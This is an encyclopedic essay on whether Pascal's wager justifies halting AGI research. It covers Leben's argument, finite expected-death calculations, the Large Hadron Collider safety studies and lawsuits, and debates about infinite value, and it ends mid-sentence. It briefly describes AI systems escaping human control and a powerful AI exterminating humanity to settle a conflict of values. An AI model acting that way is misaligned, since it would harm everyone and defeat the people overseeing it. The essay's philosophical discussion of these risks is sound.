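# Pascal's Wager and Artificial General Intelligence: Does a Small Chance of Catastrophe Justify Halting or Slowing Research?

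## Pascal's wager and the argument against building AGI

Pascal's wager is an argument for believing in God without proof that God exists. It comes from the French mathematician Blaise Pascal, whose notes were published as the *Pensées* in 1670, eight years after his death. Pascal argued that belief is the better bet because a believer gains an infinite reward if God exists, and no finite loss can outweigh an infinite reward, even an unlikely one.

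The same reasoning works in reverse for catastrophes. If a technology might end the human race, and extinction is an infinite loss, then even a slight chance of it seems to outweigh any benefit the technology could offer. The philosopher Derek Leben applied this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020). The question is whether a chance of extinction, perhaps a small one, justifies halting or slowing AGI research. It reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

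### Expected utility

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, uses two kinds of number to describe a gamble. A probability, between 0 and 1, measures how likely a state of the world is. A utility measures how much the person choosing values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

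The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pascal's Wager* illustrates the rule with a coin. A player pays $1 to bet on a fair toss; heads pays $3 and tails pays nothing. After the entry fee, the player ends up either $2 ahead or $1 behind. If utility is simply money, the expected utility of playing is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/2 × −1) = 1/2.

Staying out has an expected utility of 0, so the player should play. If the prize were $2, playing would also have an expected utility of 0, and neither choice would be better. With the $3 prize and a biased coin, the bet stops being worthwhile once the chance of heads drops below one in three. Unlike every ordinary gamble, Pascal's wager has no such break-even point.

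### Pascal's table

Pascal's notes run several arguments together. In the first, he claims that a believer gains everything if God exists and loses nothing if God does not. He then imagines an opponent who replies that the believer may be staking too much, since a life of devotion requires sacrifices. Pascal next treats God's existence as a coin toss and asks how many lives a person would have to stand to win before it made sense to stake one. The third argument, which philosophers usually call Pascal's wager, keeps the infinite prize but drops the assumption that the odds are even.

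In modern notation, the choice looks like this:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The three f's stand for any finite numbers at all. They can include the pleasures a believer gives up, however large. Let p be the probability that God exists. Two rules of arithmetic for infinity do the rest: infinity plus a finite number is infinity, and infinity multiplied by any positive number is infinity. So

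expected utility of wagering for God = (∞ × p) + f₁ × (1 − p) = ∞

expected utility of wagering against God = (f₂ × p) + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite.

The first line comes to infinity for any p above zero, whether p is one half or one in a trillion. Only someone who gives God's existence a probability of exactly zero avoids this result, because infinity times zero is, by the usual convention, zero.

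Pascal's imagined opponent objects that the right course is not to bet at all. Pascal answers, in W. F. Trotter's translation (1910), "you must wager. It is not optional." A person who puts off the decision for a lifetime has in practice chosen the bottom row.

Few philosophers accept the wager as a reason for religious belief, and Leben lists the main objections. People cannot make themselves believe something because the belief would benefit them, and even if they could, there may be something wrong with doing so. It is also unclear what an infinite utility is, and there are many possible gods, some of whom might punish belief in the wrong one. The first two objections don't apply when the bet concerns a technology, since a laboratory can stop a project without anyone having to believe anything, but the other two still do.

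### AGI, frontier AI and existential catastrophe

Researchers do not agree on what counts as AGI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and divides the adult's abilities into ten, including reasoning, working memory and the capacity to keep learning. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists.

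Some of the disagreement comes from confusing breadth of ability with level of ability, which George Musser (2026) distinguishes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Musser's examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, which is AI far beyond the human level. The distinction matters for the wager because the catastrophe that worries Leben comes from a "superpowerful" AI, and a system that merely equals a well-educated adult may fall well short of that. Someone who thinks AGI is already here therefore still has to decide what to build next.

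Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time and the research that produces their successors. A government or company acting on the wager would have to halt or slow this research, since nobody can say in advance which model will be the first dangerous one.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or some other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that no one could ever overthrow. The concept is imprecise. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) surveys several competing definitions and considers, for example, whether to measure the loss in expected value or in lost potential. Leben's argument concerns only extinction, which is easier to define but narrower than what many AI researchers fear. Bengio and colleagues describe a loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain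 it, which could happen without everyone dying.

### Leben's argument

Others had applied Pascal's reasoning to a branch of science before Leben. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument from the 1970s for a total ban on recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from different organisms. The argument called for the ban if the creation of a killer bacterium against which people would be helpless had "even the smallest possibility of occurring". Taken literally, that standard would forbid a great deal of research, because almost any new experiment has a nonzero chance of leading to disaster.

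Leben starts with a case of this sort from 2008, when the German chemist Otto Rössler went to court to stop CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, from switching on the Large Hadron Collider. Rössler argued that the machine might create a miniature black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, and several had written safety studies of colliders, but Leben says none of them declared it utterly impossible. Leben asks how probable the destruction of humanity would have to be before it outweighed the benefits of an activity, then asks the same question about AI.

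He gives the name "Anti-Natalism" to the view that the risks of AGI outweigh its expected benefits and that nobody should bring it into being. (The word ordinarily refers to the view that it is wrong to have children.) His version of the case for it has three premises:

1. If an event has a plausible chance of infinite loss, that risk outweighs any finite expected benefit.
2. AI destroying humanity would be an infinite loss.
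3. There is a plausible chance that AI will destroy humanity.

From these he concludes that the potential risks of AI outweigh any potential benefits.

In the form of Pascal's table, the infinite entry has changed its sign and moved to the row for building:

| | AGI would destroy humanity | AGI would not destroy humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Build AGI | −∞ | a finite gain |
| Do not build AGI | life as it is | life as it is |

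As before, any positive probability in the first column gives building AGI an expected utility of minus infinity. Counting an end to poverty and disease as the finite gain does not change this total.

The word "plausible" is Leben's own addition. Pascal needs only a probability above zero, but Leben requires the probability to cross what he calls a plausibility threshold before it enters the decision. He suggests that Rössler's black hole may fall short of the threshold while AI could pass it. This spares him the worst consequence of the argument about recombinant DNA, but he does not say where the threshold lies. Because a catastrophe counts for nothing just below the threshold and for infinitely much just above it, two people with almost identical estimates can reach opposite verdicts. Above the threshold, the size of the risk stops mattering. By this reasoning, engineers who cut the chance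 of extinction from 10% to 1% would have achieved nothing unless 1% fell below the threshold.

For the second premise, Leben says that extinction would destroy everything people now know and care about, a loss he describes as "perhaps" infinite. The premise itself omits that qualification, and philosophers dispute whether any loss can be infinite. For the third, he relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. The argument is that an AI could have a great many different values, so those of a very powerful AI would probably conflict with human values eventually, and exterminating humanity would be the easiest way for it to settle the conflict. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't estimate the probability, and Leben's argument requires only that the probability reach the threshold.

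Leben calls the premises, and the argument as a whole, "extremely credible", but by the end of the article he rejects the case against AI because he thinks that refusing to build it may carry its own risk of extinction. The wording of the argument leaves room for this reply. His first premise covers only *finite* benefits, while the conclusion covers *any* benefits, so an opponent of AGI has to assume that nothing infinite is at stake on the side of building it.

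The position he set out to examine still has supporters, some of whom don't rely on the wager. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) puts the question of whether to build AGI at all ahead of how to make it safe. It does not call for a ban, but it places the burden on those who want to build AGI to show that the risks are manageable.

### The finite version

The case against AGI can also do without infinity. About 8 billion people are alive. If building AGI carried a 1% chance of killing all of them, the expected number of deaths would be

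0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000.

The figure of 80 million expected deaths comes from multiplying probability by outcome, as in the coin toss. It is an average that matches none of the possible outcomes, since in 99 cases out of 100 AGI kills nobody, and in the remaining case it kills everyone. The figure also leaves out people not yet born. Even so, 80 million expected deaths is a serious objection to any project.

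One safety study of particle colliders put the chance of disaster below 2 in 100 million. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) pointed out that this bound, multiplied by the world's population at the time, still allowed for an expected 120 deaths.

In the finite version the result moves in step with the probability:

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
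|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million |
| 1% | 80 million |
| 0.001% | 80,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 |

In the finite version, making AI safer therefore matters, and so do AGI's benefits. If AGI could be expected to save more than 80 million lives, a 1% risk might be worth taking, at least on a simple count of lives. This version can also support answers between "build" and "never build". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) allows that the benefits could justify the risks if the risks were negligible, and gives "under 0.001% per century" as an example. It recommends developing AI slowly until the risk falls to that level. At today's population, a 0.001% risk would still mean 80,000 expected deaths per century.

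Most people who argue for caution about AI rely on the finite version, and some say so explicitly. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Olle Häggström (2021) says that by a "nonzero" risk he does not mean a very small one, and that he is not making an argument of Pascal's type. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people working in AI safety, when asked how likely humanity is to go extinct within a decade, answered 10%, 20%, 50% and sometimes 99%. These answers are weak evidence of the true risk, because they are informal and come from people who chose their work partly because they were worried. But they do show that these people are not resting their case on a minute probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the same point about the public debate and adds that rough expert judgement is often the only evidence available.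 When doing nothing is one of the options, someone has to decide on that basis.

An argument with finite stakes can still resemble Pascal's wager. If the stakes include the trillions of people who might live in the future, a minuscule probability of catastrophe is again enough to outweigh every other consideration. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An expected-value calculation that counts only people now alive avoids it as long as the probability is something like 1%.

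The infinite and finite versions of the argument need different defences. To defend the infinite version, one must show that extinction is an infinite loss and that its probability meets the threshold. The size of AGI's benefits then doesn't matter, provided they are finite. The finite version needs an estimate of the probability and a fair account of what the world would give up by not building AGI. A proof that no loss can be infinite would refute Leben's second premise but wouldn't change the finite version's figure of 80 million. Good evidence that the risk is one in a billion would reduce that figure to eight, but it would count against the infinite version only if one in a billion is below the threshold.

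## The Large Hadron Collider case

Physicists were answering a version of Leben's question as early as 1999, nine years before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) first ran. They wrote safety studies, critics found mistakes in some of them, and opponents of the collider went to court in the United States and Europe. The dispute left an unusually full record of attempts to estimate a tiny risk of extinction.

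The LHC runs through a 27-kilometre circular tunnel under the French-Swiss border. It accelerates two beams of protons or lead nuclei in opposite directions and makes them collide. CERN designed it for proton collisions at 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), seven times the energy of its nearest rival, as the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) notes in *The Black Hole Case*. The worry was that collisions at such energies might create something nobody could stop.

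### The three feared events

One fear was that a collider might make a microscopic black hole, an object whose gravity is so strong that nothing inside it can escape. If the black hole lasted, it might settle inside the Earth and swallow matter until the planet was gone. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might make them if space has hidden extra dimensions. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) describes this as part of a pattern in which physicists dropped one safety argument when it failed and took up another.

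Strangelets were the main worry at an earlier collider. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter, a hypothetical substance that would contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would gather electrons, as a nucleus does, and stay where it was. A stable, negatively charged one would attract and absorb nuclei, and might not stop. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) estimates that the process would end with the Earth's mass packed into a ball about 100 metres in radius. Theorists had little reason to expect negative strangelets, but Dar and his colleagues did not think theory alone could settle the question.

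Vacuum decay would destroy far more than the Earth. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it is not, a violent enough disturbance could push a small region into a lower one. That region would spread at the speed of light, and life appears to be impossible inside it.

### The cosmic-ray argument

The main reassurance comes from cosmic rays, fast particles that arrive from space. Their collisions with the Earth's atmosphere can exceed the equivalent of 100 TeV, well above the LHC's maximum, and such collisions have happened on the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. If they could destroy planets or stars, astronomers should see the damage. Comparing the number of natural collisions with the number planned for a machine gives an upper limit on the machine's risk. The astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument against vacuum decay in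 1983.

The comparison with cosmic rays is incomplete for strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, the products move at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would probably break up when it hit another nucleus. In a collider, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive and settle in the surrounding material. The Moon's survival might therefore show only that fast strangelets are harmless.

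Dar and colleagues tried to close the gap for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State that was about to start colliding gold nuclei. They turned to natural head-on collisions, which occur when two cosmic rays of similar energy meet in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars, end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. A typical galaxy has about five supernovae every thousand years. Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could add no more than half to that rate without astronomers noticing. On that assumption, a single RHIC collision had less than a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of making a slow strangelet. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so

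risk per year < (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁻¹⁹ = 2 × 10⁻⁹,

or 2 in a billion.

Dar and colleagues concluded from this that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow. At the bound of 2 in a billion a year, running RHIC for 500 million years would cause one expected catastrophe. Over its planned ten years, the bound is 2 in 100 million, which Kent used to calculate 120 expected deaths.

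The upper limit on the risk also rose a hundredfold if strangelets consumed stars very slowly. For lead collisions at the LHC, the safety margin was about 53,000 times smaller, mainly because cosmic rays of the necessary energy are much rarer. That would not rule out a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year, and Dar and colleagues advised finding a better limit.

These figures are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. Kent stresses that the true risk could be zero and, if current theory is right, is zero. But he adds that anyone who relies on a bound alone should ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were exactly that high. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Brookhaven's own safety report, seems not to have applied this test at first. According to Kent, it described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 over ten years as leaving "a comfortable margin of error",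 a remark that was withdrawn after he criticised it. The revised bounds, drawn from the survival of the Moon, ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 2 in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions.

Kent compares the bound of 2 in a billion with the British rules for nuclear waste sites, which accept at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. For an accident that would kill the whole world population of 6 billion, the same expected number of deaths gives a limit of roughly 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. The bound is about two million times higher. Kent grants that this comparison leaves out the benefits of the research, but he doubts that anyone would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

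### What survivors can observe

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out that the Earth's survival for more than 4 billion years does not prove that planet-destroying catastrophes are rare. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, because a destroyed planet has no observers. If vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the few inhabitants left would still look back on a long and peaceful past, just as we do.

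Astronomers can avoid this problem for black holes and strangelets by looking at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. The other planets in the solar system still exist, and so do many stars more than 10 billion years old. Dar and colleagues' bound also avoids most of the problem because it rests on distant stars. Vacuum decay needs a separate argument, since the bubble would travel at the speed of light and reach us at the moment we saw it.

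Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, regions of space would rarely last that long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. From models of planet formation they calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given place less than once in a billion years. The Brookhaven report suggested that natural collisions were at least a thousand times more likely to set off a disaster than a collider was. So

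risk from colliders per year < 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²,

or 1 in a trillion, which they called "reassuringly small".

Kent disputed this figure too. *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* argues that a constant danger which begins only once a planet exists would affect early and late planets equally, so we could infer nothing about it from the Earth's late formation. This objection is sound for black holes and strangelets but much weaker for vacuum decay, which would also stop later planets from forming in the region it destroyed. The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper relies on the formation date only for vacuum decay. Kent's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the factor of a thousand falls to ten on the Brookhaven report's most cautious assumptions. This would raise the bound to 1 in 10 billion a year.

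### Three arguments about black holes

Once theorists had shown that the LHC might make black holes, CERN needed a new safety case. A 2003 CERN report relied on Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes are thought to lose energy and evaporate. Nobody had observed it, and in 2004 a respected theorist questioned it. CERN then commissioned further work, which led to Giddings and Mangano's *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). The paper makes three arguments, and the second and third each assume that the previous one has failed.

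The black holes would evaporate. Several independent derivations support Hawking's result, and so does the general rule in quantum mechanics that a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law forbids it. Giddings and Mangano know of no law that would protect a black hole made from ordinary particles, and they expect it to last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

*If the black holes did not evaporate, they would probably carry an electric charge.* The colliding quarks are charged, so the black holes would often start out charged. Cosmic rays would have made the same objects, and charged ones would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, yet both have survived. A black hole could be dangerous at the LHC but harmless in nature only if it lost its charge without evaporating. Physicists know of no theory in which this happens, because both processes depend on the same quantum principles.

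*If the black holes were stable and neutral, we would see their effects on dense stars.* How fast a black hole grew inside the Earth would depend on the distance at which extra dimensions begin to affect gravity. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), the black hole would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars such as white dwarfs and neutron stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe. The ranges overlap, so at least one of these arguments applies at any distance. To be cautious, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

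Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that the danger had not been ruled out, and Johnson writes that Giddings and Mangano answered some of his points but not all. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) applied the same kind of analysis to a proposed 100 TeV collider and included previously unconsidered ways that nature might produce black holes.

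Giddings and Mangano gave no overall probability of disaster. Johnson thinks physicists had learned from the RHIC dispute to avoid giving such numbers, and he cites a CERN official who told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that staff had instructions to call the probability zero.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

The chance that a safety study is mistaken affects how much weight its conclusion deserves. Kent made this point in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), calling even a one-in-a-million chance of error "far from negligible" when the Earth is at stake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg expressed it as a formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2008).

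Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the study's argument is sound. The catastrophe must happen either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, this becomes

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

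A safety study gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe X if the study's argument A is sound. The total risk also includes P(X|¬A)P(¬A), the probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe occurs.

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, and a reader gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the reader still thinks disaster very unlikely, and puts it at one in a thousand. Then

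P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 0.000001001.

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. If a report declared disaster impossible, setting P(X|A) to zero would remove only the first product and leave exactly one in a million. The correction hardly matters for larger risks, where it might move an estimate from 10% to 10.001%.

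Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical journals to show that serious flaws are common enough to matter. The study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 articles would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physics may be more reliable, but it has had failures with high stakes. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Dar and colleagues' argument has about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the argument was meant to rule out.

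Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the LHC. They counted the destruction of the Earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths and supposed, for illustration, that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the machine. The probability of disaster must then stay below

1,000 / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

The risk from argument failure is only part of the total, so it must stay below this limit too. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw could be no more than 0.15%. The same limit gives these figures for other degrees of confidence:

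| Chance that the safety argument is flawed | Highest acceptable chance of disaster if it is |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0015% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.015% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 15% |

Ord and colleagues concluded that the safety report "should not be the final word", and that a multidisciplinary group should estimate how likely the argument was to fail and how many expected deaths would be acceptable. They did not conclude that the LHC was dangerous. They also praised Giddings and Mangano's method, because an additional argument that doesn't share the others' weaknesses makes it less likely that all of them fail.

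The weak point in this reasoning is the chance of disaster given a flaw, for which nobody has good evidence. Ord and colleagues think it would be overly bold to put the figure below 0.15% without a substantive argument. But a bad argument for safety doesn't make a machine dangerous, and most errors in such an argument wouldn't make its conclusion false. In their own main example, RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found the flaw in its safety case, and repairing the flaw produced a bound that was reassuring again. A physicist who thought the chance of disaster given a flaw was one in a billion could accept the formula and go on working.

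Ord and colleagues concede that their own paper might be wrong too. If there is a 90% chance that readers should simply believe the reported one in a billion, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right, the combined figure is

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is still a hundred times the reported risk. They don't think their method would forbid everything, down to dropping a pencil, but it does mean that a very small number in a safety report should rarely be taken at face value.

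### The lawsuits

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC. In their complaint they warned of black holes, strangelets and a runaway reaction set off by magnetic monopoles (hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole). The defendants were CERN, two US government agencies that had helped to pay for the machine, and the American laboratory Fermilab. Wagner and Sancho relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the environment.

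The case depended on whether American participation in the collider was a "major federal action" under the National Environmental Policy Act. The government put its contribution at $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and the United States had no vote on CERN's council. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction. The court also held that the European precautionary principle, which the plaintiffs had invoked, did not bind the United States. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in the political process.

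Wagner appealed and lost in August 2010. The appeals court held that he had failed to show a "credible threat of harm" and so had no standing to sue, as Symmetry reported in *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010). The court added that the US government did not control the LHC and was the wrong party to sue. The court came closest to judging the danger itself in its remark about a credible threat, but it did not examine the physics.

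Leben's account of the European litigation focuses on Rössler, but the court papers Johnson cites name other plaintiffs, Schröter in Switzerland and Germany and Goritschnig at the European Court of Human Rights. The Swiss courts dismissed the action because a treaty gives CERN immunity from legal process in Switzerland. In Germany the plaintiffs tried to make the government use its CERN membership to prevent the machine from running at full power. They failed, and by early 2009 they had taken the case to the Federal Constitutional Court. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures in August 2008 in a short email that gave no reasons.

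Johnson explains that American judges, even when they have jurisdiction, seldom issue an injunction (an order to stop) against something merely risky, because they would have to rule on an injury that may never happen. Regulators normally deal with such dangers, but no international agency sets binding safety standards for particle accelerators.

Courts have nonetheless stopped risky activities. In a 1946 case, a railway in Kentucky sued a coal company whose mining might cause a landslide onto the tracks. The trial judge refused to intervene because a landslide would hit a passing train only by an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court reversed him and said that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule is as absolute as Pascal's reasoning and would stop most mining and most railways. But the case involved a more ordinary risk, since the trial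 judge had already found that the ground would probably slip, and everyone understood how a landslide could kill passengers.

In his later article, Johnson argues that judges considering experiments at the edge of knowledge should examine the people who vouch for the experiment rather than try to calculate its risk. Judges should ask whether those people's careers depend on the experiment and how much room their reasoning leaves for judgement. By that standard, CERN's case had weaknesses. All five members of its safety group came from its own theory division, and one of them, John Ellis, later called the reviews "a foregone conclusion". He meant that the cosmic-ray argument always settles the matter, but the remark would not reassure a judge who wanted an open inquiry.

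A court can use Johnson's test to decide how far to trust a safety report, but not to work out how likely the disaster is, because someone with a career at stake may still be right. Kent would deal with the problem earlier, by having society agree on acceptable limits before anyone plans a particular experiment. He also wants people with no stake in the experiment to help assess it.

### After the machine started

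The LHC first circulated beams in September 2008 and broke down nine days later, as Legal Planet noted in *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009). A faulty electrical connection led to an accident that damaged 53 magnet units and released six tonnes of helium into the tunnel. A magnet had already failed in a test the year before, and the director of Fermilab, which had built it, admitted that four engineering reviews had missed "some very simple balance of forces". Though unrelated to black holes, the two accidents are evidence that skilled people can check their work repeatedly and still miss something basic, which is what the formula for argument failure assumes.

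Collisions began in November 2009. The LHC reached 8 TeV in its first run, during which physicists discovered the Higgs boson. It restarted at 13 TeV in 2015, and no catastrophe followed from either run.

It is tempting to say that this proved the critics wrong, but a safe outcome says little about a small risk. Suppose that in 2008 someone thought it equally likely that the LHC was harmless and that it had a 1% chance of destroying the Earth. Survival was certain on the first view and 99% likely on the second, so the probability of the second view should now be

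(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.497.

Years of safe running have lowered this person's estimate from 50% to 49.7%. If the feared risk had been one in a million, the change would be too small to notice. Even this small shift is doubtful by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, because anyone alive to do the calculation was bound to find that the Earth had survived.

The Moon's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, for a similar reason. In a note added to his paper in 2015, Kent explained that the Brookhaven bounds correspond to a danger at which cosmic rays would have made, on average, one dangerous strangelet on the Moon during its history. Even at that level of danger, there is an e⁻¹, or about 37%, chance that they would have made none and the Moon would have survived.

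Some of the feared catastrophes would also be slow. In Johnson's reading of Giddings and Mangano, a stable black hole might take 300,000 years to consume the Earth if space has one extra dimension. The evidence against that possibility comes from the ages of white dwarfs, and the LHC's years of operation without incident add nothing to it.

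## Is human extinction an infinite loss?

Leben's second premise, that extinction would be an infinite loss, separates his argument from the finite version. Philosophers have tested the idea of infinite value mainly on Pascal's wager, where the reward is infinite. Most of what they found applies to extinction too.

### The coin toss

In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003), the philosopher Alan Hájek grants Pascal all his premises and argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow. He builds on a point that Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff made in the 1980s. Imagine a person who tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the person wagers against God and has some finite expected utility, f. The expected utility of the whole plan is

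(1/2 × ∞) + (1/2 × f) = ∞.

Half of infinity is still infinity, so tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright. Decision theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy, and a die or a lottery ticket would work as well as a coin. Hájek adds that a person who ignores the wager and goes out for a beer also has some chance of ending up a believer, so going out for a beer has infinite expected utility too. By the same reasoning, every possible action ties for best, which makes deliberation useless. Hájek takes this absurd result as a refutation of using such infinities in decision theory.

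When the infinity is a loss, the tied options rank last instead of first. Suppose a government tosses a coin to decide between building AGI and halting, and halting carries no risk of extinction. The toss has an expected utility of minus infinity, the same as building, while halting has a finite value. Halting would still be the best choice under the wager, so the coin toss alone does not undermine Leben's table.

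But the wager favors halting only if a halt brings the chance of extinction down to exactly zero. Some country might break the ban in secret, and an asteroid or an engineered virus could kill everyone without AI. If extinction by AI is an infinite loss, so is extinction by asteroid, which would destroy the same things. Halting, building and every other option then have an expected value of minus infinity, so the wager can't rank them. Leben's plausibility threshold could break the tie only if the total risk of extinction under a halt fell below the threshold while the risk from building stayed above it.

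Environmental ethics has the same difficulty. Some writers give nature infinite value to express an absolute duty to protect it. Bartha and DesRoches explain in *The Relatively Infinite Value of the Environment* that this view makes saving a large habitat count for no more than saving a small one.

### Monton's reply

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can’t Evade Pascal’s Wager*, defends Pascal by considering what happens after someone leaves belief to chance. Suppose a person rolls a die, resolving to believe in God only if it shows a one, and it shows a four. The person is still an unbeliever with finite prospects, so whatever made the first roll rational makes it rational to roll again. With repeated rolls, a one will eventually come up with probability 1, and anyone who foresees this might as well believe at once.

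Hájek claimed in an endnote that losing the toss changes nothing, because the loser still has infinite expected utility whatever comes next. Monton answers with the example of a raffle ticket that has a 10% chance of winning $500. The ticket is worth $50 before the draw and nothing after it has lost.

The two philosophers disagree less than they seem to. Monton admits that his reply fails for people who might come to believe without trying, since their ordinary lives already have infinite expected utility. He also says that a plan to start believing in 50 years has infinite expected utility today, a problem his reply does not address.

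Monton's reply doesn't save the wager about AI, because a halt that leaves some risk of extinction resembles the exception he admits. A second toss is worth making only if it could lead to something better, and here both results have an expected value of minus infinity. The problem of delay also applies, because by this arithmetic a government that planned to work on AGI for 50 years and then halt would do no worse than one that halted tomorrow.

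### Ranking the options by their risk

Most people would say that a 1% chance of extinction is better than a 10% chance, however bad extinction is. In 1994, George Schlesinger proposed a similar rule for Pascal's wager, that when expected utilities are infinite, we should choose the act with the best chance of winning the prize. Hájek and Jackson discuss the intuition behind this rule in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. Anyone offered a 10% or a 90% chance of an infinite reward should take the 90% chance, but if the reward is an ordinary infinity, both options have the same expected utility.

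Half of ∞ is still ∞, but some infinite numbers get smaller when halved. Hájek considers replacing ∞ with one of these, ω, from a system called the surreal numbers. He objects that ω + 1 is greater than ω, whereas Pascal held that nothing could improve on salvation. This is a serious problem for Pascal's theology but hardly matters for AI, because people can worry about extinction without believing it is the worst thing conceivable.

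Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, avoids new numbers by measuring outcomes against one another. Take a base point Z that is at least as bad as any outcome under discussion. With ordinary finite utilities u, the utility of A relative to B is

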